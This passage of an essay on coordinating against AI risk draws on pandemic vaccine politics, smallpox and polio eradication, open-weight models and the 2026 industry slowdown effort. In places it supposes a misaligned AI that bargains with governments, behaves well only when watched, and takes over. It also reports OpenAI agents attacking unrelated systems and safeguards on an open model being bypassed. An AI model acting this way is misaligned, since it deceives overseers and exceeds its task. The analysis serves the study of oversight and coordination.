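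This seems to me a good argument for national self-interest, but not quite for rivalry. The American government would have wanted vaccines early even if China had not been developing any. A common fund with $10 billion in the spring of 2020 could have placed many of the same orders, although the example also shows why no such fund existed. Buying helps only if it adds to supply, and once the factories were at full capacity, a country that outbid another just took the other's place in the queue.

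Racing could also have made the vaccines less safe. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before any large trial. In September the heads of nine Western companies, all competing for the same market, publicly promised not to seek approval until large trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective. They kept the promise, which is encouraging for anyone hoping AI companies might do the same. But they gave up little by doing so, since the main Western regulators were already asking for that evidence and could refuse to approve a vaccine without it.

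### What states changed afterwards

The Panel called in May 2021 for a pandemic treaty within six months, but the WHO's member states did not adopt the Pandemic Agreement until 20 May 2025. The WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, though it gives the organisation no power to order a lockdown, a travel ban or a vaccination campaign. Under its most important provision on sharing, participating manufacturers are asked to make 20 per cent of their production available to the WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation.

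The agreement is not yet in force. States cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them, and at least 60 must then ratify the agreement. They missed their original deadline for the annex, May 2026. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that at talks that September they were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover, what a country must do when it finds one, and which laboratories and databases should take part. The WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that by November they were aiming to have it ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027.

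In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO because foreign companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Once a country has handed over a sample or a genome, it has nothing left to bargain with, so it wants a firm promise of vaccines beforehand. This is a commitment problem like those Fearon described. The annex is meant to set the terms in advance, but Gavi doubts that agreements made in calmer times can guarantee how governments will behave in an emergency. It thinks planners should expect hoarding and export bans, and recommends building vaccine factories in more regions so that one country's ban does less damage.

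In response to the pandemic, states also amended the International Health Regulations in 2024 to add a higher level of alarm, a "pandemic emergency". The United States rejected the amendments and left the WHO in January 2026. President Trump had ordered the withdrawal on his first day back in office a year earlier, citing the organisation's handling of the pandemic, its failure to reform and the size of American payments. The WHO lost its largest funder, and the new agreement will not bind the country that spent most on developing vaccines in 2020.

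### A virus and an AI as common threats

Governments quarrelled over masks and vaccines although nobody was trying to divide them. A misaligned AI able to plan and bargain could deliberately set them against each other. If an AI had offered a working vaccine in March 2020 to a government already blocking mask exports to its neighbours, that government might well have accepted the vaccine for its own citizens in return for computing power and a promise not to interfere.

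An AI could also be harder to detect than the virus was. People without symptoms spread COVID-19 unnoticed, but doctors in an ordinary hospital could still recognise that something was wrong and alert others. An AI could deliberately behave well whenever anyone was checking, and the first people to see evidence of a problem might be employees of the company that built it. Like a country facing travel bans, that company would have reasons to keep quiet. No government wanted more of the virus, but AI is useful and profitable until it goes wrong, so even those who take the danger seriously give up benefits by holding back.

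In other ways COVID-19 was a harder test. Most people could survive it, which weakened the motive to make sacrifices for strangers. *The Economist*, quoted by Gavi, put excess deaths at 23.8 million by June 2023, about 0.3 per cent of the world's population. Smallpox, which states eradicated together, killed roughly three in ten of the people it infected. A danger that might kill or disempower everybody should provide a much stronger motive. In the climate game, groups reached their target more often when the risk was 90 per cent.

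A divided humanity can mount a united defence against AI only if governments believe in the danger early enough. In 2020 many governments acted when their hospitals began to fill, and they still had time to save millions of lives. A takeover by a capable AI might have no stage at which the harm is obvious but most of the world can still respond. The experience of SARS suggests that a smaller AI disaster would be a more effective warning than another report, though the countries that suffered it might be the main ones to learn from it.

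Vaccines also allowed a rich state to protect its own people first, which gave it a reason to pay for research and a temptation to hoard the results. Some defences against AI, such as securing a country's own computer networks, work in the same way. But no state can fully protect itself this way from a powerful AI that somebody else has built, so it has to persuade the builder to stop or take more care. Governments had to change the behaviour of billions of people to slow COVID-19, whereas only a few companies and states can currently train the most capable AI models.

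## Smallpox eradication, AI containment and the weakest-link problem

Restraint is easier to arrange because only a few companies and states need persuading, but one refusal could still undo the agreement among the rest. Public health officials faced the same problem with smallpox, since every country had to keep vaccinating as long as the virus was spreading in any one of them. The world still eradicated the disease in the middle of the Cold War.

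### Three ways in which contributions combine

Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good is simply the total of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that there are other possibilities. If n people contribute x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, the amount X that everybody enjoys may follow any of three rules:

- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
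- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, …, xₙ)
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, …, xₙ)

Clean air depends on the sum of everyone's contributions, since a tonne of soot does the same harm whoever emits it. Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link was a low-lying round island where each citizen builds the sea wall along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch of wall and floods everyone. His example of a best shot was several missile batteries firing at one incoming warhead, where a single hit saves everybody and a second adds nothing. If three people contribute 2, 5 and 8, the benefit is 15 under the sum, 2 under the weakest link and 8 under the best shot.

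The rule also affects the temptation to free-ride. An islander who builds a low wall gets flooded along with the neighbours, so each islander has reason to build as high as the others. With the missile batteries, everyone would prefer somebody else to buy one. Harrison and Hirshleifer therefore expected the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. Their experiments, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), strongly confirmed this.

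Scott Barrett, who later ran the threshold experiments with Dannenberg, applied these distinctions to international problems in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot problem, because one capable state could do it for everybody. Cutting greenhouse gases depends on the sum of all countries' efforts, and eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link. Barrett put agreements not to do something, such as test nuclear weapons, in a separate category called mutual restraint.

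### The arithmetic of containment

AI containment here means nobody builds or releases an AI too dangerous for people to control. Suppose one violation is enough to cause disaster, and each of n actors independently complies with probability p. The chance that all comply is pⁿ.

| Number of actors | Each complies with probability 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 73% | 86% | 97% |
| **5** | 59% | 77% | 95% |
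| **10** | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| **20** | 12% | 36% | 82% |

If each of twenty actors has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its word, at least one will probably break it, and containment without checks would succeed only 36 per cent of the time. If inspectors could stop four violations in five before they did any harm, each actor's chance of causing a disaster would fall from 5 to 1 per cent, and containment would succeed 82 per cent of the time. Cutting the number of actors from twenty to four, without any checks, would achieve almost the same result.

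The longer containment must last, the more likely it is to fail. If three actors each independently comply with a probability of 0.95 a year, the chance that all three comply for ten years is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent.

Actors do not really decide independently. If they tend to break the rules for the same reason, such as a new belief that the danger is imaginary, their violations will cluster and the chance of full compliance will be higher than the table suggests. If each actor has a 95 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply still cannot exceed 95 per cent. But suspicion that others will cheat can lower each actor's chance of complying, since there is little point in making a sacrifice that somebody else is about to waste.

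### Fear of one low contributor

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) shows how much damage such suspicion can do. In each round of its experiment, 14 to 16 students chose a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. Each earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number anyone had chosen, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each student therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. After each round the students learned the lowest number and chose again.

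No player could gain by choosing a lower number than the rest of the group. Crawford (1997) observes in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* that the players were uncertain only about each other's choices. In the first round, only 2 of the 107 students in seven groups chose 1, and nearly a third chose 7. By the tenth round, 72 per cent were choosing 1, and 1 was the lowest number chosen in every group. Students who had seen a low number protected themselves by choosing lower, which gave the others a reason to do the same.

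Pairs did far better, and most of those who stayed together settled on 7. The payoffs may explain this. If a player thinks that each of the others will choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is better than choosing 1 when the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. A player with one partner therefore needs to be only a little more than 50 per cent sure that the partner will choose 7, while a player with 14 others must be about 95 per cent sure of each of them, because 0.95¹⁴ is close to one half.

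This seems to conflict with Harrison and Hirshleifer's results, but their players chose in turn, so a later player could see an earlier contribution and match it. The students in the larger groups chose low numbers because they feared someone else would, not because they were free-riding. When van Huyck and colleagues removed the cost of choosing a high number, nearly everyone chose 7.

Large groups can also do better if they grow slowly. In an experiment published in 2006, Roberto Weber started with pairs and added members who had seen how the earlier rounds went. Some of his groups were still choosing high numbers when they reached twelve members, but groups that started with twelve were not. An agreement on AI might work better if it began with the two or three most capable states and admitted others once there was a record of compliance. But none of these players could earn more by choosing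 a low number while everybody else chose 7, whereas a company might earn more by continuing to develop AI while its rivals hold back.

### How smallpox ended

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed to the WHO's assembly that the world eradicate smallpox. The assembly agreed the next year but provided little money, and the United States was putting most of its effort into malaria. In 1966 the assembly narrowly approved a larger programme, which began in 1967 under Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist. Smallpox was then infecting perhaps 10 to 15 million people a year and spreading continuously in 31 countries.

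Both superpowers contributed to the programme. The Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of freeze-dried vaccine, which survived in hot countries without refrigeration. The United States paid for a campaign in twenty countries of West and Central Africa and sent many of the specialists. The whole programme cost roughly $300 million. The affected countries paid about two-thirds of this, and foreign donors paid the rest.

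Rich countries had a selfish reason to pay for eradication. The United States had its last smallpox case in 1949, but by one estimate it was still spending about $150 million a year on vaccination and other protection against the disease. It could have paid for the entire programme itself and recovered the cost in about two years. Likewise, a rich citizen on Hirshleifer's island does best to pay for a poor neighbour's wall if the neighbour can't afford one.

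The programme also reduced what each country had to do. Health workers first planned to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of every population, but found they could often stop an outbreak by tracing each patient and vaccinating the people nearby. Poor countries could manage this even when they could not reach everyone. Smallpox suited this method because it caused an unmistakable rash, did not live in animals, and rarely spread from people without symptoms, and because one dose of vaccine gave years of protection.

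Even so, one country's failure could undo another's success. Bangladesh, then East Pakistan, had eliminated smallpox by 1970, but refugees returning from India after the 1971 war brought it back. The country didn't eliminate it again until 1975. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Merca, Somalia, who fell ill in October 1977 and recovered. The WHO's assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

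The Soviet Union, which had proposed the programme and given most of the vaccine, was also developing smallpox as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a senior official in its biological weapons programme who emigrated to the United States in 1992, said that this work continued after eradication and that the military stockpiled tonnes of the virus. The Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning biological weapons in the 1970s.

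Inspectors could find out whether smallpox was still spreading in a country by going house to house with a picture of the rash, but they could not check a secret Soviet laboratory that way. Containing AI would be more like checking the laboratory, although a large AI project needs buildings, electricity and chips, which are much harder to hide than freezers of smallpox virus.

### Why polio is still here

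Governments began a campaign against polio in 1988 and hoped to finish by 2000. The disease is now rare almost everywhere, but the wild virus still circulates continuously in Pakistan and Afghanistan. The Express Tribune's *2 new polio cases confirmed in K-P as total reaches three* (2026) reports that Pakistan's cases fell from an estimated 20,000 a year in the early 1990s to 31 in 2025. Afghanistan had 21 cases in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026), and 50 in 2026 by early November.

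That later total comes from Herriman's *Polio* (2026), which reports that the virus in three Pakistani cases was genetically linked to Afghanistan. Afghan officials attribute their own outbreak to refugees returning from Pakistan. Both accounts can be right, since the virus crosses the border in both directions. The two countries have timed vaccination campaigns to coincide. Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 10th polio case of 2026* (2026) describes a December campaign for more than 45 million children, which Pakistan announced when it had found only ten cases that year.

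Polio is medically harder to eradicate than smallpox. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus can spread for months before anyone notices, and children need several doses of vaccine. Distrust has made eradication harder still. In 2003 leaders in northern Nigeria stopped vaccination because of rumours that the vaccine sterilised girls, and the virus spread from there to about twenty countries. In 2011 the CIA used a fake hepatitis vaccination campaign in its search for Osama bin Laden in Pakistan. Taliban commanders later banned polio vaccinators from areas they controlled, and children there lost their protection.

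The campaigns against smallpox and polio are evidence that states can supply a weakest-link good when they can see where efforts are failing and help those places. Polio is the closer parallel to AI because the danger can spread unseen and some of the people whose cooperation matters have reasons to refuse it.

### Models that nobody can recall

A company that runs an AI on its own computers can monitor its use, block dangerous requests or withdraw it. The company permanently loses those options when it publishes the model's weights, or trained parameters. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private systems that nobody monitors. If a developer discovered six months after a release that the model was pursuing its own goals, the developer could only ask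 people to delete their copies. AISI also credits open-weight models with benefits, including privacy, lower costs and safety research that requires access to the weights.

Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached those scores earlier with models they kept private, so the gap with the most advanced systems is probably longer.

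How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones also depends on the ability measured. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, found that the best open-weight model for cyberattack and defence scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. That model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Open-weight developers are keeping pace, but these figures do not show them steadily catching up.

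If only the leading closed companies stopped, an open-weight model might reach their level in three to seven months. It could take longer, because trailing developers learn from the leaders' products and published research, and after a halt they would have to work out more themselves.

They also have good commercial reasons to publish. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it was short of computing power. Publishing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own machines and spread its use. The American government considered a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against one, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

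### How far AI containment depends on the weakest link

The weakest-link rule fits the worst case well, in which one copy of a misaligned AI could take over. Restraint by nineteen developers would achieve little once the twentieth had released it. But unlike smallpox and COVID-19, AI is profitable. Even when safety depends on every developer's restraint, each may be tempted to break it, as in a prisoner's dilemma. AI containment therefore belongs with Barrett's agreements on mutual restraint.

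In the smallpox campaign, the weakest link was usually a poor country that wanted to be rid of the disease and needed help, and paying it to comply was cheap. In AI, the weakest link would, for now, be one of the few companies or states with enough money and talent to train a leading model. Paying it to hold back could cost as much as it hoped to earn.

Lesser dangers fit the weakest-link rule less closely. If an open-weight model helps criminals break into computers, the harm depends on how capable the model is and how well everybody else has prepared. Restraint by the most capable developers still delays and reduces the harm. Economists call this kind of protection a weaker-link good, where the smallest contribution counts most but the others also matter.

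### Chips as a way to reduce the number of actors

Containment is easier when fewer actors can break it, and the supply chain for advanced chips is the part of AI production that depends on the fewest companies. The circuits on the most advanced chips are so small that manufacturers print them with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that do this. Each machine makes the light by hitting tiny drops of molten tin with a laser about 50,000 times a second, and uses mirrors that only Zeiss can make smooth enough. ASML and its partners took about two decades to get the technology into commercial use.

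TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips, and only Samsung and Intel have comparable factories. Owning the chipmaking machines isn't enough to produce advanced chips, because a new plant can cost more than $20 billion and its engineers have to carry out hundreds of steps almost without error. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need. An agreement among a few governments could let them track where large numbers of new chips go, although they can't count copies of a file.

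This control works much better on training than on use. Karnofsky's calculations about copies imply that chips already in private hands could run many copies of a released model. Training also becomes cheaper. If better methods and hardware cut the cost of reaching a given level of capability by two-thirds a year, a system that costs $10 billion today would cost about $120 million in four years, which hundreds of companies could afford.

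Rivalry may also weaken chips as a control point. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, partly to keep its lead, and China has responded by spending heavily on a separate supply chain. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype machine that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. If China succeeds, containment will require the consent of more actors. Export controls meant to win a race can therefore make a later agreement harder, though without them China might already have more of the most capable systems.

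### Could the strongest defend everyone?

One reply is that containment need not be perfect if the most capable companies or states can use their own AI to protect the rest. Defence would then be a best-shot good, meaning that it depends on the strongest contributor, and these defenders would have fixed vulnerabilities before a weaker dangerous AI could exploit them.

Something like the weakest-link problem arose in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and at first gave it only to trusted defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which also has strong cyber abilities. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past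 its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but a US government centre also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations.

The head start lasted about four months. Defenders used it well, but flaws still have to be fixed after they are found, and a fix protects users only once they install it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could work out how to attack Firefox from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The strongest defender can find a flaw on everyone's behalf, but users remain exposed until the slowest step in delivering the fix is complete.

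After a wave of serious vulnerabilities in October 2026, Lambert argued in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that the growing effort to repair software was a sign that the system was working, although the people responding to attacks were under strain. This view is reasonable for ordinary cyberattacks, because society can survive and learn from them.

Defence is less reassuring if one successful attack would be fatal. A defence that stops each attack with probability 0.99 has only a 13 per cent chance of stopping all of 200 independent attacks (0.99²⁰⁰). Containment is difficult for the same reason. Defence must also be fast enough. A software company can release a fix within days, but if an AI attacked with an engineered disease, a vaccine might take as long as the COVID-19 vaccines did.

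The reply also depends on the strongest AI being on the defenders' side. A developer that can't tell whether its best system is misaligned might be relying on the most dangerous system to protect everyone. To keep its system the strongest, the developer has to work faster than its rivals, which leaves less time to check for misalignment. Two rival states may each want to be the one that defends the world, and neither wants to depend on the other's AI for its safety.

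The protection the best shot can give also depends on where the dangerous AI is running. Repairing software in other countries usually needs only the consent of the people who use it, but shutting down an AI in a rival's data centres without the rival's agreement would mean attacking the rival.

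## The attempt by AI companies to slow down together in 2026

Most of the companies that train the leading closed models are American, and their executives know each other, so they should find it easier to agree on restraint than two hundred governments would. In 2026 several of their leaders said publicly they wanted to slow down together. The companies had already begun to make their safety rules depend on what their competitors did.

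### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards its models need before release. Since April 2025, it has said that OpenAI may lower these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has changed, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, announce that it is lowering them, and remain more protective than the other developer.

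Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, with an exception for extreme emergencies. A footnote in the October 2024 version added an exception much like the one OpenAI adopted six months later. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if other developers did not, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it had a significant lead and thought the risk of catastrophe was high.

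Each company can reasonably say that a sacrifice achieves little if a rival undercuts it. But such rules let one careless developer weaken everyone's safeguards. Suppose three companies keep their safeguards at level 10 and a fourth releases a comparable system at level 4. The first three could all drop to 5 and still be more protective than the fourth. OpenAI's other conditions are meant to prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

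### The July statement and Amodei's plan

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a slowdown in case one was needed, but they did not ask for the slowdown itself.

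The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. In an assurance game, such knowledge makes restraint less risky.

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for an actual slowdown. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was that in July a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger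 models from the weak ones available then. He argued that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for safety research.

His plan had three steps:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
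- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the heads of three rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, publicly agreed the same day. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already been in talks with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

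The companies found it easier to agree on slowing down than on how to measure it. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies individually adopt "common limits" and not cross each one until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. One measure he suggested was pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures in reply but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss while its models became much better at AI research.

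### The White House accord

President Trump rejected Amodei's call and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". But on 29 September he signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's term for AI, with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of protection. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

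These measures concern how companies check their models rather than how fast they build them. The accord also created no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

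On 3 December the companies and the president's AI task force agreed on deadlines. Each company must have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by 31 December. A plan for technical controls on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons is due by the same date, according to CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026). Minimum internal controls are due by the end of January. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026).

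Each company will also hire its own auditor. Companies hire their financial auditors too, but those auditors work to legal standards and can be punished for approving false figures. Nobody has yet set comparable standards for judging whether an AI model is safe, so an audit's findings will depend heavily on whom the company chooses and what it lets the auditor see.

### Evaluators inside the companies

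The first step of Amodei's plan has gone furthest. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

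An evaluator inside the company could notice a large training run months before the public did, which addresses the problem of secret progress that Fudenberg and Koh analysed. But METR can verify a promise to slow down only if the promise is precise enough to check. METR can only publish its findings, whereas a bank examiner reports to a regulator that can order the bank to change. Its access also depends on the company's continued consent.

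OpenAI's agreements came two months after Anthropic's commitment, which fits what Amodei calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. That may have happened here, but OpenAI was also under pressure after its July incident and had signed the White House accord, which also called for outside evaluators.

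### What one company's delay buys

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone nine months earlier, and although it made this delay without other companies, the delay was short and other research continued.

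The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated what these steps achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the median results of its model:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| **14-day wait after every new model** | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
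| **60–90-day wait after every new model** | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week pretraining delay sets dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low. Each week of delay therefore gains about half a day or less.

A 14-day wait achieves more than a six-week pretraining delay because it repeatedly stops the newest model from helping to build the next one, provided the company keeps to it as AI takes over more of the research. The pretraining delay happens only once, and Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods with the help of existing models in the meantime. Suppose that during each 14-day wait, research continues with the older model at half the speed. Each wait then delays progress by seven days, for a total of four weeks if four more generations of models are needed.

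Amodei proposes making the longer waiting period a legal requirement for all frontier companies. Lifland's estimate of two to five months for this period's effect assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. Even so, the estimate is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Amodei would also have the government block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, which could add further delay. Lifland prefers to limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which the United States could not manage without an international agreement.

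None of these estimates is very certain, and they measure only how much later a capability arrives. The extra time could matter more if a company used it to fix a serious weakness. For example, if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its models' weights much harder to steal, the benefit will last far longer than two or three days. But if a rival was going to reach the dangerous capabilities first, a delay at Anthropic would not postpone their arrival at all.

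Amodei described the six weeks as "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This can be consistent with Lifland's estimate that the delay barely slows a company's research, since a model that reaches customers six weeks late may still lose sales to a rival. A company acting alone could therefore lose sales for little safety benefit, which helps explain why Amodei wants the others to be bound as well.

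### Why the companies cannot simply sign a pact

Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

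Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competing on price before a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the Sherman Act does not let courts decide that competition itself is bad for the public. The same objection could apply to a pact to slow AI. An agreement to delay a technology can also be illegal. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the carmakers settled by promising not to do so.

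Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies could begin without one. On 18 September, six days after the first essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of other paying customers. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They cited as evidence the essay, the rival executives' public support for it and the July statement.

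The executives had answered each other in public, and no signed agreement has come to light. A court may well decide that publicly supporting an idea is not the same as agreeing to carry it out. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage chief executives from saying "we will slow down if you do", since the plaintiffs may be able to use such statements as evidence. In an assurance game, companies need this kind of reassurance to build trust.

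American law still leaves room for a good deal of cooperation:

| What companies might do | Likely position under American competition law |
|---|---|
| Slow down by individual decision | Lawful, as the plaintiffs in the lawsuit accept |
| Ask the government together for rules or an exemption | Lawful |
| Share safety research, test methods and warnings of security flaws | Usually lawful if they leave out prices and product plans |
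| Write technical safety standards through an open standards body | Usually lawful if the standards do not unfairly exclude competitors |
| Agree on a maximum speed or on release dates | Risky without a law that requires it |

Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter stating whether the department intends to sue. The letter gives some reassurance, but customers can still sue. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, competition lawyer Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

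*AI & Antitrust* (2026), by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports the views of a panel of competition experts. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law, but many wanted the authorities to issue guidance. One warned that some industries had used safety as an excuse for standards that suppressed competition. Another thought AI companies had already shown that they lacked the incentive to protect the public, and wanted binding regulation instead.

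Regulation would largely solve the legal problem, because a company that obeys a speed limit set by law has made no agreement with its rivals. Amodei's second essay therefore puts more weight on legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and the waiting period. Pachocki's proposal is to avoid an agreement by having each company adopt the common limits individually. This is legally safer than a pact, but it becomes more like one the more each company's restraint depends on assurances from the others.

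### Critics and the companies' replies

One common complaint is that a slowdown would protect the companies already ahead. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they could slow down together. The administration saw this as an attempt to keep competitors out. In Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption. The Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

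These critics have good reason to be suspicious, since a cartel would also benefit from releasing models more slowly and spending less on each. The strength of their charge depends on the form of the slowdown. A costly licence would burden small companies most, while a speed limit that applied only at the frontier would let companies behind it catch up. Open-weight developers, who are a few months behind, would gain most from such a limit. Anthropic's proposals also include measures that a company seeking protection from competition would be unlikely to want. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he opposes any weakening of companies' legal liability for harm.

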